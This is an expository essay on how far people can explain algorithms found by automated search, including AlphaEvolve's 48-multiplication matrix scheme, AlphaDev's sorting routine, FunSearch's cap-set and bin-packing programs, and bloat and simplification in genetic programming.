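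Finding a transformation that removes the complex numbers from all 48 terms at once would be hard, so Dumas and colleagues first looked for symmetry. They used a group of 32 transformations that map the scheme to itself, only reordering its terms. The group divides the 48 terms into two families, one of 16 and one of 32, and the whole scheme can be rebuilt from the group and one term from each family. Four transformations generate the group, so they only needed a change of coordinates that made those two terms and four transformations rational, and they found one. The new coefficients are fractions such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the scheme works in any number system that allows division by two.

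The two families also show that the 48-term algorithm differs from Strassen's recursion in more than the number of terms. The weights in each factor of a term form a small matrix, whose rank is the number of linearly independent rows. All three matrices have rank 2 in each of the 16 terms of one family and rank 1 in each of the 32 terms of the other. In the recursion, the matrices have rank 4 in one term, rank 2 in 12 terms and rank 1 in 36. A change of coordinates can't alter these ranks, so removing one term from the recursion and changing coordinates can't produce the 48-term algorithm.

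A second paper from 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* by Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, deals with the additions and scalings that a scheme needs to form the factors and combine the products. The number 48 counts only multiplications. The first rational version needed 315 additions and scalings, and a better choice of coordinates reduced that to 204. When the scheme is applied recursively all the way down, the total number of operations is roughly a constant times n^2.7925, and the constant fell from 10.84 to 7.375. It falls to 5.667 if the computer first converts the matrices into a more convenient form. In the new coordinates, the weights for A and B are also the same up to order and sign, which is easy to miss in the original.

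Fewer multiplications do not always mean less work. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices of numbers in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations. The improved scheme takes 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, or 252. It makes sense only when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying two blocks then takes far more operations than adding them. The best version of Strassen's recursion for 4×4 matrices takes 49 multiplications and 156 other operations, so the newer scheme saves one block product but needs 48 more block additions. If the blocks are multiplied in the ordinary way, the newer scheme uses fewer operations in total once each block has about 25 rows. Actual running time also depends on how quickly the machine can move the blocks through memory.

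### Is the 48 beyond human explanation?

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *ResearchEVO* that AlphaEvolve and similar systems deliver code with "no explanation of why the discovered solution works", and that they leave the explaining to people. This is a fair description of what such systems output. The claim that no person can explain AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication matrix algorithm is much stronger, and whether it is true depends on which fact about the algorithm needs explaining.

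People can check that the algorithm is correct without trusting AlphaEvolve. The tensor for 4×4 matrices has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. For each cell, they add up the 48 terms and compare the sum with the 0 or 1 that belongs there. A computer does this almost instantly, and a patient person could do it on paper.

People also understand a good deal about its structure. It can be described by two terms and four transformations instead of 48 separate terms. This shorter description led Dumas and colleagues to a version that uses rational numbers instead of complex ones. That result also tested the description, because a wrong account of the symmetry would not have produced a correct version.

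Nobody has explained why this group, acting on two terms like these, should produce the multiplication tensor. Dumas and colleagues list the symmetries of several well-known schemes, including the one with 48 multiplications, and say that "their structural origins remain unclear". The count of seven follows from the triangle, whereas people identified the symmetry of the 48-multiplication scheme only after the scheme had been found. A good explanation would also have implications for other matrix sizes, as the simplex argument does. For 4×4 matrices, that argument guarantees a scheme with 61 multiplications, but it doesn't help explain the one with 48.

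Nobody knows whether 48 is the minimum, either. The minimum may depend on the number system. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme works only modulo 2, where the 48-multiplication scheme fails because it requires division by two. Mathematicians have proved the minimum for some small formats, but for most, including 4×4, the best known schemes use more multiplications than the proven lower bound.

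The same gap exists for schemes that people found by hand. Laderman's 3×3 scheme uses 23 multiplications, and in 2022 Kauers and Moosbauer put the best proven lower bound at 19. Its symmetries appear on the same list of unexplained ones, although Sedoglavic himself had earlier used symmetry to derive the scheme from a variant of Strassen's. The 48-multiplication scheme therefore seems to lack an explanation mostly because people know so little about small matrix products. The search made this worse only by leaving no derivation to examine. The scheme is also only about a year old, whereas mathematicians had almost half a century to look for a reason for Strassen's seven multiplications before Grochow and Moore published theirs.

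A machine can also find numbers for a method that people understand well. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) studies ω, the smallest exponent such that multiplying two very large n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations. Nobody knows its value. For 40 years, every improvement in the upper bound on ω has used the laser method, a mathematical technique for designing multiplication algorithms indirectly. The current form of the method ends in a large optimization problem, and any feasible solution provably gives a valid bound on ω.

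Dupont and colleagues solved a version with about seven million adjustable numbers and lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Their gradient-based optimizer accounts for about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to that optimizer account for the rest. Nobody will read the seven million numbers for meaning, but the theorem explains why they give a bound, whatever process found them.

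### AlphaDev's saved instruction

AlphaDev searched for small savings in short sorting routines. Programs that sort long lists often break them into short pieces and sort each piece with a fixed routine for three, four or five elements, so a tiny saving in such a routine is repeated an enormous number of times. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev looked for these savings in assembly code, the list of elementary instructions that a processor carries out. An instruction typically copies a value, compares two values, or copies a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way.

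AlphaDev writes programs by playing a single-player game. At each turn, it is given the program so far and the contents of the processor's storage after running that program on a set of test inputs. A move appends one instruction. The reward depends on how many outputs are correct and on either the program's length or its measured running time. For sorting three elements, the test inputs cover every order in which the elements can arrive. To choose a move, AlphaDev searches through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggests promising moves.

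AlphaDev found a program for sorting three elements that has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. Its program for four elements matched the benchmark of 28, and its program for five has 42 instructions, compared with 46 in the benchmark. Mankowitz and colleagues then worked out how the three-element program manages with one fewer instruction.

The human benchmark follows a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons in which each step swaps two values if they are in the wrong order. Call the three values A, B and C. The network first puts B and C in order, so from then on B ≤ C. Its last two steps then produce these outputs:

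first: min(A, B, C)

second: max(min(A, C), B)

third: max(A, C)

AlphaDev's program computes min(A, B) for the first output and computes the other two outputs as before. Since B ≤ C, min(A, B) is already the smallest of all three values. With A = 5, B = 2 and C = 7, both versions give 2, 5, 7. Leaving C out of the minimum takes one fewer instruction.

This explanation also makes it possible to tell when the trick fails. Without the first step, B and C could be 7 and 2. With A = 5, the shortened program would then output 5, 7, 5, and the 2 would be lost. A programmer who knows why the trick works can look for other places where an earlier comparison guarantees an order. Mankowitz and colleagues say that the same argument applies to many similar pieces of larger networks. They found a related simplification in a network for eight elements, where min(A, C, D) can be replaced with min(A, C)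 because D is never smaller than min(A, C).

The argument about min(A, B) doesn't depend on the neural network, just as the random walks didn't depend on AlphaTensor. A person can check the argument without knowing which search found the program. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a search that makes random edits to a program. When they started it from a near-optimal program, it found programs as short as AlphaDev's for three, four and five elements, though for three and five it had to try far more programs.

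### Is a shorter program faster?

The saved instruction explains why the program is shorter. It also explains why the program should be faster, if running time falls with the number of instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues report that length and running time are correlated in programs without branches, where the processor runs every instruction in order instead of jumping to different parts of the code. They could therefore reward AlphaDev for shorter programs and expect those programs to be faster.

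Mankowitz and colleagues' own results show that shorter programs aren't always faster. Routines that accept lists of different lengths need branches, and for these a program's length was often a poor guide to its speed, so they had AlphaDev optimize the measured time instead. When they prepared the five-element routine for the standard C++ library, they chose a 43-instruction program over a 42-instruction one because it led to a more efficient C++ version. The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for five elements and about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute these gains to both the lack of branches and the min(A, B) trick, so the shorter length explains only part of them.

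After a brute-force search through roughly 10³² programs, Mankowitz and colleagues claimed that no program for sorting three elements has fewer than 17 instructions. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) gave a 14-instruction program that uses a loop. Since they might have meant only programs without branches, he also wrote a branchless one with 15 instructions. It compares all three pairs, packs the outcomes into a single number, and uses that number to look up where each value belongs.

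The brute-force search probably covered only programs that the game allows. Mankowitz and colleagues used a subset of the processor's instructions, and their game lets a program read each memory location only once, whereas Neri's loop reads at least one location more than once. If the search was limited in this way, 17 is the minimum for their search space, and they were wrong to call it the minimum for sorting.

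Neri also wrote the ordinary sorting network in plain C++, with one simple operation per line. Recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions, and it is easy to see what each is for. Three read the values, three write them back, and each of the three comparisons takes four. The compiled program is one instruction longer than AlphaDev's, but it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast in Neri's benchmarks, depending on the compiler and processor. He thinks someone had very likely written it before.

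These are one person's measurements of a very small routine. Such short programs are hard to time, which is why Mankowitz and colleagues spread their final measurements over 100 machines. But that person's version was faster in all six comparisons he reports, on two brands of processor and with two compilers.

A likely reason is that modern processors work on several instructions at once. An instruction that needs the result of an earlier one has to wait for it, so a program with fewer instructions can still be slower if more of them have to wait. Neri did not test this. A test could use several correct programs of the same length, some with longer chains of waiting instructions than others, and predict how they will rank in speed before timing them. People can fully explain how AlphaDev saved an instruction, but until someone runs such a test, they can only partly explain how much time that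 saves.

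## Does searching over readable code make discoveries understandable?

The matrix schemes in the previous section are tables of coefficients, and mathematicians had to look for their structure after a search had found them. A search can instead look for a short program that generates the solution, and people may learn something by reading the program. This has worked at least once, in 2023, when researchers noticed a symmetry in a program from FunSearch, a search that uses a language model, and used it to find a better result. But FunSearch also wrote the four-line packing program whose behaviour Herrmann and Pallez couldn't predict by reading it.

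### How FunSearch writes a program

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch to several problems, including the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to 0, 3 or 6 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no larger one exists. Adding 02 would break the rule, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 0 in the first position and 3 in the second. For n = 8, there are 6,561 lists and far too many collections of them to check.

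People write most of the program. This fixed part, called the skeleton, gives every list a priority, sorts the lists by priority and then adds each one in turn unless it would break the rule. FunSearch changes only the function that computes the priorities, which at first returns zero for every list. Because the skeleton enforces the rule, a bad priority function produces a small cap set, but not an invalid one.

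Each prompt shows the language model two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of a third for the model to complete. The evaluator runs the new version and stores it if it works. FunSearch keeps the stored programs in separate populations called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best program on a surviving island.

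Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected programs to be easier to understand than ordinary search results because a structured solution usually has a short description. One of their constructions contains 237,984 vectors, but a program of only a few lines generates it. FunSearch also picks shorter programs more often when it builds its prompts, and a model trained on human code tends to write code that resembles it. They report that the programs are "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". This is a weak standard, since hardly anyone can learn much from a list of 237,984 vectors.

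### A symmetry in the code

The largest known cap set for n = 8 had 496 lists. FunSearch found one with 512, in only four of 140 runs. Its priority function depends partly on whether certain digits match: the second and eighth, the third and seventh, and the fourth and sixth. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used these matches to write the set out by hand as four groups of 128 lists. The first group contains every list without zeros in which at least two of the three pairs match. Exactly half of the 256 lists without zeros qualify, because each pair is as likely to match as not. The other groups are less tidy. The second, for example, uses eight particular choices of four positions, which the construction simply spells out one by one.

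Reading the code was more useful in a related problem, finding lower bounds on the capacity, which measures how fast cap sets grow. The capacity is at least the nth root of the size of any cap set with n digits, so the new set gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. Mathematicians already had a higher lower bound of 2.2180. The better bounds come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set with 12 digits that raised the bound to 2.2184.

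The priority function for this set compares each digit only with the digits four and eight positions before it, wrapping around at the start of the list. The 12 positions therefore fall into four groups of three, and rotating the digits within any group leaves the priority unchanged. A reader can see this symmetry in the code, even though the code also subtracts 6.3 in some cases and 2.2 in another for no apparent reason.

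A symmetric priority doesn't guarantee a symmetric set, because lists with equal priority enter one at a time and an early one can block a later one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues checked the set, found that it had the symmetry, and restricted the next search to sets with this kind of symmetry. That left far fewer candidates, so FunSearch could handle longer lists. A set of 15-digit lists raised the bound to 2.2194, and a set of 24-digit lists raised it to 2.2202. The bound rose about four times as much after they read the code as it had before.

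The symmetry was useful in cases that nobody had used to find it, which has not been shown for most explanations of machine-found designs. It doesn't explain why symmetric sets do so well, and the results are still far below the best upper bound on the capacity, 2.756. Mathematicians also often try symmetric solutions anyway, as Grochow and Moore did with matrix multiplication schemes, so the program's contribution was to indicate which symmetry to try.

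### A packing rule that people can read

FunSearch also produced rules for online bin packing, where the aim is to fit items into as few bins as possible. Items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. A common rule called best fit puts each item into the fullest bin that can hold it, while first fit uses the earliest bin that can. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin. The skeleton puts the item into the highest-scoring bin, or the earliest of these if there is a tie.

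Herrmann and Pallez studied two of these functions in detail. FunSearch evolved the first, c12, for bins with a capacity of 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers spread evenly from 20 to 100. The score depends only on how much space the item would leave in the bin:

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
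| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when two partly filled bins have 65 and 75 units free and an empty bin has 150. The item would leave 5, 15 or 90 units, which score 2, 0.97 and 0.99. c12 puts it in the first bin, which has the highest score, as best fit would. Without the first bin, c12 would put the item in the empty one. Best fit would instead use the bin with 75 units free and leave 15 units, which no later item could fill because the smallest size is 20. Under c12, that bin stays available for an item of size 68 to 75, as about one in ten are, which would leave at most 7 units.

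The differences between the scores from 0.9 to 0.98 never matter, though they look carefully tuned, because an empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99. As a result, c12 never leaves between 8 and 21 units. Herrmann and Pallez point out that five of the function's eleven branches can be deleted without changing what it does. They tried a simpler version, which uses best fit if the item would leave less than 7 units and otherwise uses first fit among the bins where it would leave more than 21. In 1,000 tests with 500 items each, it used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of them and never differed by more than one.

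On these tests c12 needed 2.0% fewer bins than best fit. If c12 does better because it avoids wasting small gaps, it should beat best fit only when there are many items, because keeping bins open helps only if suitable items arrive later. Herrmann and Pallez varied the number of items and found that c12 did worse than best fit on average with fewer than 90 items.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed the main idea. They wrote that several of their heuristics put an item in a nearly full bin only if it fits very tightly, and otherwise leave a larger space, to avoid small gaps that nothing is likely to fill. So people got most of the explanation for c12 by reading the code, and the experiments made it precise.

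### A packing rule that people can't read

FunSearch evolved the second function, c14, for bins with a capacity of 100 and items that average about 40. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, it first computes

f = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

where c is the largest free space in any bin, or 100 if one is empty. It then makes the score negative for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. At this point the function is still fairly easy to follow. A bin that the item would fill exactly has a positive score, and if there is no such bin, an empty one nearly always scores highest.

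The last line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. If an item of size 40 arrives and the bins have 45, 70 and 100 units free, in that order, their scores before the last line are −76.9, −25.6 and −6.4, so the empty bin, with 100 units free, scores highest. After the last line the scores are −76.9, 51.3 and 19.2, and the item goes into the bin with 70 units free. If the first two bins are swapped, the final scores become −25.6 for the bin with 70 units free, −51.3 for the one with 45, and 70.5 for the empty bin, so the same item opens a new bin. Only the order of the bins has changed, and there is no apparent reason in the packing problem for the order to matter.

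Herrmann and Pallez think reading the code stops being enough at this line. The subtraction favours a bin that is fairly empty or follows a fairly full one, so they compared c14 with worst fit, a rule that uses the emptiest open bin. They ran c14 on 50,000 items and checked each decision against what worst fit would have done. When both rules reused a bin, they usually chose the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit would not have. Herrmann and Pallez measured how much space worst fit would have left in those cases and found that c14 tends to open a new bin when that space would be less than about 20.

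They summarize c14 as filling a bin exactly if possible, otherwise using the emptiest bin if that would leave more than about 20 units free, and otherwise opening a new bin. This threshold, which they later give as 21, is the one missing from the code, and they describe only the experiments that helped them find it. The summary is also only approximate. In the swapped example, it would put the item into the bin with 70 units free, leaving 30, but c14 opens a new bin.

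### Two thresholds instead

Herrmann and Pallez turned what they had learned into a rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. If an item would leave at most *a* units free in some bin, it goes into the fullest such bin. Otherwise it goes into a bin that would still have more than *b* units free, chosen by first fit, worst fit or best fit. If there is no such bin, it goes into a new one.

For the items c12 was made for, the best thresholds were a = 5 and b = 24, with first fit as the second step. This rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 on average. For c14's items, the best rule used a = 1 and b = 21 with worst fit, and it beat c14 by 0.12%. These margins are small, and some of the advantage may come from tuning, because Herrmann and Pallez chose the thresholds by trying many pairs on the same kinds of items. Even a tie would support their main point, because two numbers with a clear meaning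 would then do as well as c14's formula. All their runs, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop.

The new rule is also much easier to predict. If every item had size 20 and the thresholds were those for c14's items, each bin would receive three items and keep 40 units free. A fourth item would leave 20 units, which falls between the two thresholds, so the rule would put only three items in a bin that could hold five. A person can predict this without running anything, and would know to lower b if items of that size became common.

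Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing that something better than best fit existed may have helped them. They call this informed exploration and say it isn't insight from the language model. That seems fair for c14, whose code doesn't contain the idea in any form they could use. But they also had two working programs whose decisions they could study one by one, and the new rule came out of that study. They acknowledge that their work resembles the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed, in which researchers look for interesting features in a solution found by a search.

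Researchers disagree over whether FunSearch's programs are interpretable partly because they use different standards. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare a program with a raw list of numbers, and even c14 does fairly well by that standard. Herrmann and Pallez apply their stricter test of whether a reader could have predicted the program's success. Both c14 and a function from Evolution of Heuristics, a later search that writes a description in words alongside its code, fail that test.

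That function shows that a description can make code harder to understand. One comment describes a line as penalizing large bins, but the line adds 0.8 to a bin's score if the item would leave free space of more than three times its own size, and only 0.3 otherwise. The item goes to the bin with the highest score, so the line favours large bins.

### Packing different items

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested whether rules like c12 and c14 work on other kinds of items. It compared five evolved heuristics with five standard ones on 6,064 packing problems from 12 data sets. Best fit, a standard heuristic, did best overall, using 5.85% more bins than a simple lower bound (the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin). Most of the evolved heuristics did poorly on problems unlike those they were evolved on. The worst was c14, which used 113.21% more bins than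 the lower bound and came last on every data set.

Herrmann and Pallez cite this result as evidence that the evolved heuristics don't generalize, but Sim and colleagues name c12, which came second overall, as an exception. Its code suggests why it did well. Many of the data sets have bins with a capacity of 1,000 or more, where few items leave between 8 and 21 units free, so c12 would rarely skip a bin and would behave mostly like first fit. Nobody can make such a simple prediction from the code of c14.

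Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the heuristics by tuning their constants. This changed c14's average result by less than 1% and made c12 slightly worse, even on new problems like the ones FunSearch had used. The poor results of c14 therefore seem to come from its structure, and an engineer couldn't fix it just by choosing better exponents.

### A rule in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change a whole file of code, up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch changes a single function of up to about 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of samples from its language models instead of millions. Engineers can also have a language model grade each program for qualities such as simplicity and add that grade to the program's score. This lets a search favour readable programs directly, although a program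 that a language model grades as simple may still be hard to predict.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a simple heuristic, found by its system, that helps Borg assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It reports that the heuristic had been in production for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It lists interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment as the advantages of having the heuristic as readable code.

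These are good reasons for a company to prefer code to a neural network. If jobs start to pile up on the wrong machines, an engineer can trace the calculation for one job, find the term responsible and change it, without knowing why the rule recovers 0.7% rather than 0.3%. Predictability is less certain, because c14 was also a short piece of ordinary code. Engineers could test it by predicting how much the rule would save under a different mix of jobs, then running a simulation to check.

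Another AlphaEvolve result is easier to explain. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips to remove some unnecessary bits, and checks confirmed that the new circuit still performs the same function. Engineers can completely understand why the new circuit is more efficient, because it does the same job with fewer bits.

Other companies now use AlphaEvolve too. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the logistics company FM Logistic improved its routing efficiency by 10.4% over already heavily optimized solutions. That figure, like the 0.7%, comes from AlphaEvolve's developer and measures how well a design works rather than how well people understand it.

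### Do the edits come with reasons?

Unlike random mutation, a language model can write a reason for each edit it makes during a search. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model proposes enlarging an image classifier and replacing Adam with AdamW. It reasons that a larger network can learn more complex features and that AdamW is generally the better optimizer. Both reasons are sensible and testable. But the evaluator scores the two changes together, so a higher score would not show which one helped, or whether either helped for the reason given.

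Many edits only adjust numbers. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs from four open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve. A language model sorted each edit into one of nine types, and people who labelled a sample of 200 edits mostly agreed with it. Changing a constant was the most common type of edit, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. On mathematical tasks, the best program typically had 1.7 times as many numbers as the starting program, but only 1.33 times as many lines. Readers may be unable to explain the added numbers.

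The history of a program is at least short. On the mathematical tasks, the chain from the starting program to the best one had a median length of six, so a person could read all of it in an afternoon and rerun each step. Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30% of the lines added during a run were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier, so someone who reads the full record of a run should not expect to see one idea develop steadily.

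Some gains are also specific to the evaluator. On one programming contest problem, the system ShinkaEvolve raised its score on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, where another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. An explanation of ShinkaEvolve's public gain would have to cover the public tests as much as the program.

### Programs that only find the answer

Romera-Paredes and colleagues could learn from the admissible set program because it describes the set. AlphaEvolve can instead evolve a search algorithm that looks for the solution. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs which build a solution directly suit highly symmetric problems, and that evolving a search algorithm works better for others. People can read the search algorithm, but the answer it returns may be another long list of numbers. The matrix scheme with 48 multiplications was found by an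 evolved search algorithm, so mathematicians still had to work out its symmetry from the coefficients.

Such an answer can still be useful in a proof. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions researchers who used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely any efficient algorithm can approximate the solutions to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. These limits are theorems, so people can check them, as they can check the matrix schemes.

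People can also learn about a problem by preparing a search. They have to give AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, and their first versions often miss something. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

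## How much of an evolved program does any work?

An evolved program usually contains code that does nothing. Deleting some branches of FunSearch's packing rule c12 changes none of its decisions, and older kinds of search leave far more unused code. A reader who can't tell which lines matter may look for a reason behind all of them. People can often find the lines that matter by deleting code and rerunning the program, but this method is not always reliable. In one evolved electronic circuit, parts with no apparent connection to the output turned out to affect it.

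### Introns and bloat

Genetic programming, the classic way to evolve programs, usually works on trees of operations, called expression trees. The tree for x·x + x has an addition at the top with two branches. One branch multiplies x by x and the other is a single x, so the tree has five nodes. If crossover replaces the single x with the branch x − x from another tree, the result is x·x + (x − x), which has seven nodes but computes only x².

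Some systems store a program as a list of instructions instead, which makes idle code easier to see:

a = x · x

b = a + 7

y = a + x

The second line has no effect on the output because no later line reads b. Such code is called an intron, after similar stretches of DNA. If a search keeps adding introns without a matching gain in score, the growth is called bloat.

Whether code counts as an intron can depend on the inputs. *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (Nordin and Banzhaf, 1995) distinguishes global introns, which have no effect on any valid input, from local introns, which have no effect on the cases used for scoring but can affect other inputs. Suppose a search for a program that computes x² tests candidates only on 0, 1, 2 and 3. The program "if x < 4 then x·x, else 0" gets a perfect score. Its "else 0" branch is a local intron because none of the test inputs reach it, but it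 makes the program return 0 instead of 25 when x = 5.

Nordin and Banzhaf measured introns by replacing each instruction in turn with one that does nothing. If the program's output stayed the same in every test case, they counted the instruction as an intron. This test misses pairs such as a = a + 1 followed by a = a − 1, because replacing only one of them can change the output. When they evolved programs to fit a polynomial, total length eventually grew exponentially, while the working part stayed short and the average score kept improving. So a program's length is a poor guide to how complicated its working part is.

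### Why programs bloat

Nordin and Banzhaf thought that introns spread because they protect a program from crossover. In their runs, crossover most often made a program much worse, and the next most common result was no change at all. A cut that lands in an intron is usually harmless, so a program with many introns passes on more intact copies. They expressed this as an effective fitness:

fₑ = f · (1 − p_c · p_d · Cₑ/Cₐ)

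Here f is the program's score, p_c is the probability that a copy goes through crossover, and p_d is the probability that a crossover in working code does harm. Cₑ is the length of the working code and Cₐ is the total length, so Cₑ/Cₐ is the chance that the cut lands in working code.

With p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 1, a program with 10 working nodes has an effective fitness of 0.55f if it has 20 nodes in total, and 0.82f if it has 50. The longer program therefore leaves about one and a half times as many intact copies, even though both programs do the same thing.

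The formula also favours shorter working code. If the 20-node program replaced five of its working nodes with introns, its effective fitness would be 0.775 times its new score, so it could lose up to 29% of its score and still spread as fast as before. Nordin and Banzhaf considered this undesirable in most cases, but they also thought that the pressure towards short working code helps programs cope with new data. When they tried a moderate direct penalty on total length, the introns disappeared and the search failed to reach the best solution.

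In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) studied growth in programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail. They explain the growth by the fact that there are usually many more long programs with a given score than short ones, so the extra code doesn't have to protect the working code. For example, if any of ten harmless instructions can follow a program's working code, there is one version with no padding, ten with one extra instruction and a hundred with two. Once improvements become rare, most surviving programs score the same as their parents, and a search that wanders among programs with equal scores will mostly find long ones.

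A follow-up, *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1998), evolved the ant with mutation instead of crossover. It compared runs with and without selection by score and concluded that selection causes the growth. Bloat therefore doesn't require crossover. However, introns may still protect programs, because they can also absorb harmful mutations, which is an advantage only when programs are selected by score.

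Later theorists, Poli among them, tracked average size directly. If crossover swaps a 3-node branch of a 20-node tree with an 11-node branch of a 30-node tree, the offspring have 28 and 22 nodes, and the total is still 50. As long as crossover treats both parents alike, the expected average size in the next generation is Σ ℓ·p(ℓ), where p(ℓ) is the probability that the search selects a parent of size ℓ. Programs can grow on average only if the search tends to select larger parents. One proposed reason it does so is that repeated swapping produces many very short programs and a few long ones. The very short ones are usually too simple to score well, so selection removes them and the average rises.

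More than one of these explanations may apply to the same run. It is less clear how far they apply when a language model writes the candidates. *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, a blog post by an academic, notes that language models tend to write complete, valid and readable programs, unlike classic genetic programming. A language model is unlikely to add x − x, even if there are many ways to do so. Engineers can also limit program growth in advance. In *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants*, Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025) ran random mutation alongside a language model and limited the mutated programs to graphs of a fixed maximum size.

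Pelleriti and colleagues found that programs grew modestly during language-model searches, but a line count doesn't measure how many lines affect the output, and c12 suggests that some don't. Researchers could easily find out by running the 1995 test on these programs, disabling each line in turn and checking whether the output changes.

### Three ways to simplify a program

The safest way to remove introns is algebra. A simplifier applies rules such as x − x = 0 and z + 0 = z, which hold for every input, so the shorter program always gives the same answers as the original. The simplifier can only remove introns that its rules cover.

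Numerical simplification runs each branch on the training cases and replaces it with something simpler that gives the same or nearly the same values. If x is always between 0 and 0.1 in those cases, sin(x) and x differ by less than 0.2%, so the simplifier might replace sin(x) with x. That replacement would be wrong at x = 3, where sin(x) is only 0.14.

Trial deletion removes a piece of a program, reruns the program, and keeps the deletion if every training result is unchanged. It can be done without knowing what the code means. Spector and Helmuth (2014), in *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*, wanted to spare people from interpreting and maintaining overly large programs. Unlike algebra, trial deletion can remove local introns, so it can change what a program does on new data. In the x² example, it could remove the condition and the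 last branch, leaving x·x, which is correct everywhere.

### Do simplified programs generalize better?

*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) tested how often such repairs happen. The researchers started with about 900 programs that a system called PushGP had evolved for 24 introductory programming exercises. All passed every training case, but about a third failed on new cases. Deletions are made in a random order that can affect the result, so the researchers simplified each program 100 times with each of five versions of trial deletion. Some versions could also restore pieces deleted earlier, to get out of dead ends.

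Most programs shrank to half their size or less. Counting every simplified version separately, the results on new data were:

| | Failed after | Worked after |
|---|---|---|
| Failed before | 102,617 | 53,787 |
| Worked before | 3,735 | 289,265 |

Simplifying the programs raised the share that worked from 65% to 76%. When the original had failed, 34% of the simplified versions worked, and when the original had worked, only 1.3% of them failed. On one exercise, most of these new failures came from versions of a single program. Simplification likely causes such failures by deleting code that handled a kind of input missing from the training cases.

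This is good evidence that removing code can help, because it compares the same programs before and after. Helmuth and colleagues also found that failing programs were more likely to start working if they were small after simplification. That is weaker evidence, because harder exercises may also need larger programs. The five exercises with the worst results on new data were among those with the largest simplified programs.

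They caution that the results may not carry over to other systems. PushGP programs don't generally grow during a run, so their unnecessary code isn't bloat in the usual sense. Some of that code also has a use even if it never runs, because a Push program may use the number of instructions waiting to run as a constant. Deleting one of those instructions changes the constant, but replacing it with an instruction that does nothing is harmless, so two of the five versions could make such replacements as well as deletions.

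### Taking apart an evolved learning algorithm

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole learning algorithms from empty programs, using basic operations such as addition, sine and matrix multiplication. Each algorithm has three parts. Setup runs once at the start, Predict gives an answer for an example, and Learn receives the correct answer and adjusts the stored numbers. The best algorithm learned to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a simple two-layer neural network.

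The raw program has 26 instructions. An automatic analysis traced which ones feed into the final prediction and removed the nine that don't, including all four in Setup. One of the nine computed a cosine that fed only one other instruction, whose result the program overwrote before using it. The raw program for the optimizer Lion also had to be cleaned up.

Real and colleagues then removed a sine because the accuracy barely changed without it. The sine probably mattered little because it acted on the prediction error, which lies between −1 and 1, and in that range a number and its sine differ by at most 16%.

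To interpret the rest, they picked out six sections of code that looked interesting and removed them one at a time. After each removal they retuned all the constants, so that a drop in accuracy would not merely reflect constants that suited the old program. Two removals made no significant difference. The other four did:

| Section | What it does | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise | Adds a random vector u to the input x in one copy and subtracts it in another | 0.16% |
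| Multiplication | Computes the output as (x + u)ᵀW(x − u), where W holds the weights | 1.46% |
| Gradient scaling | Scales every gradient to length 1 | 1.20% |
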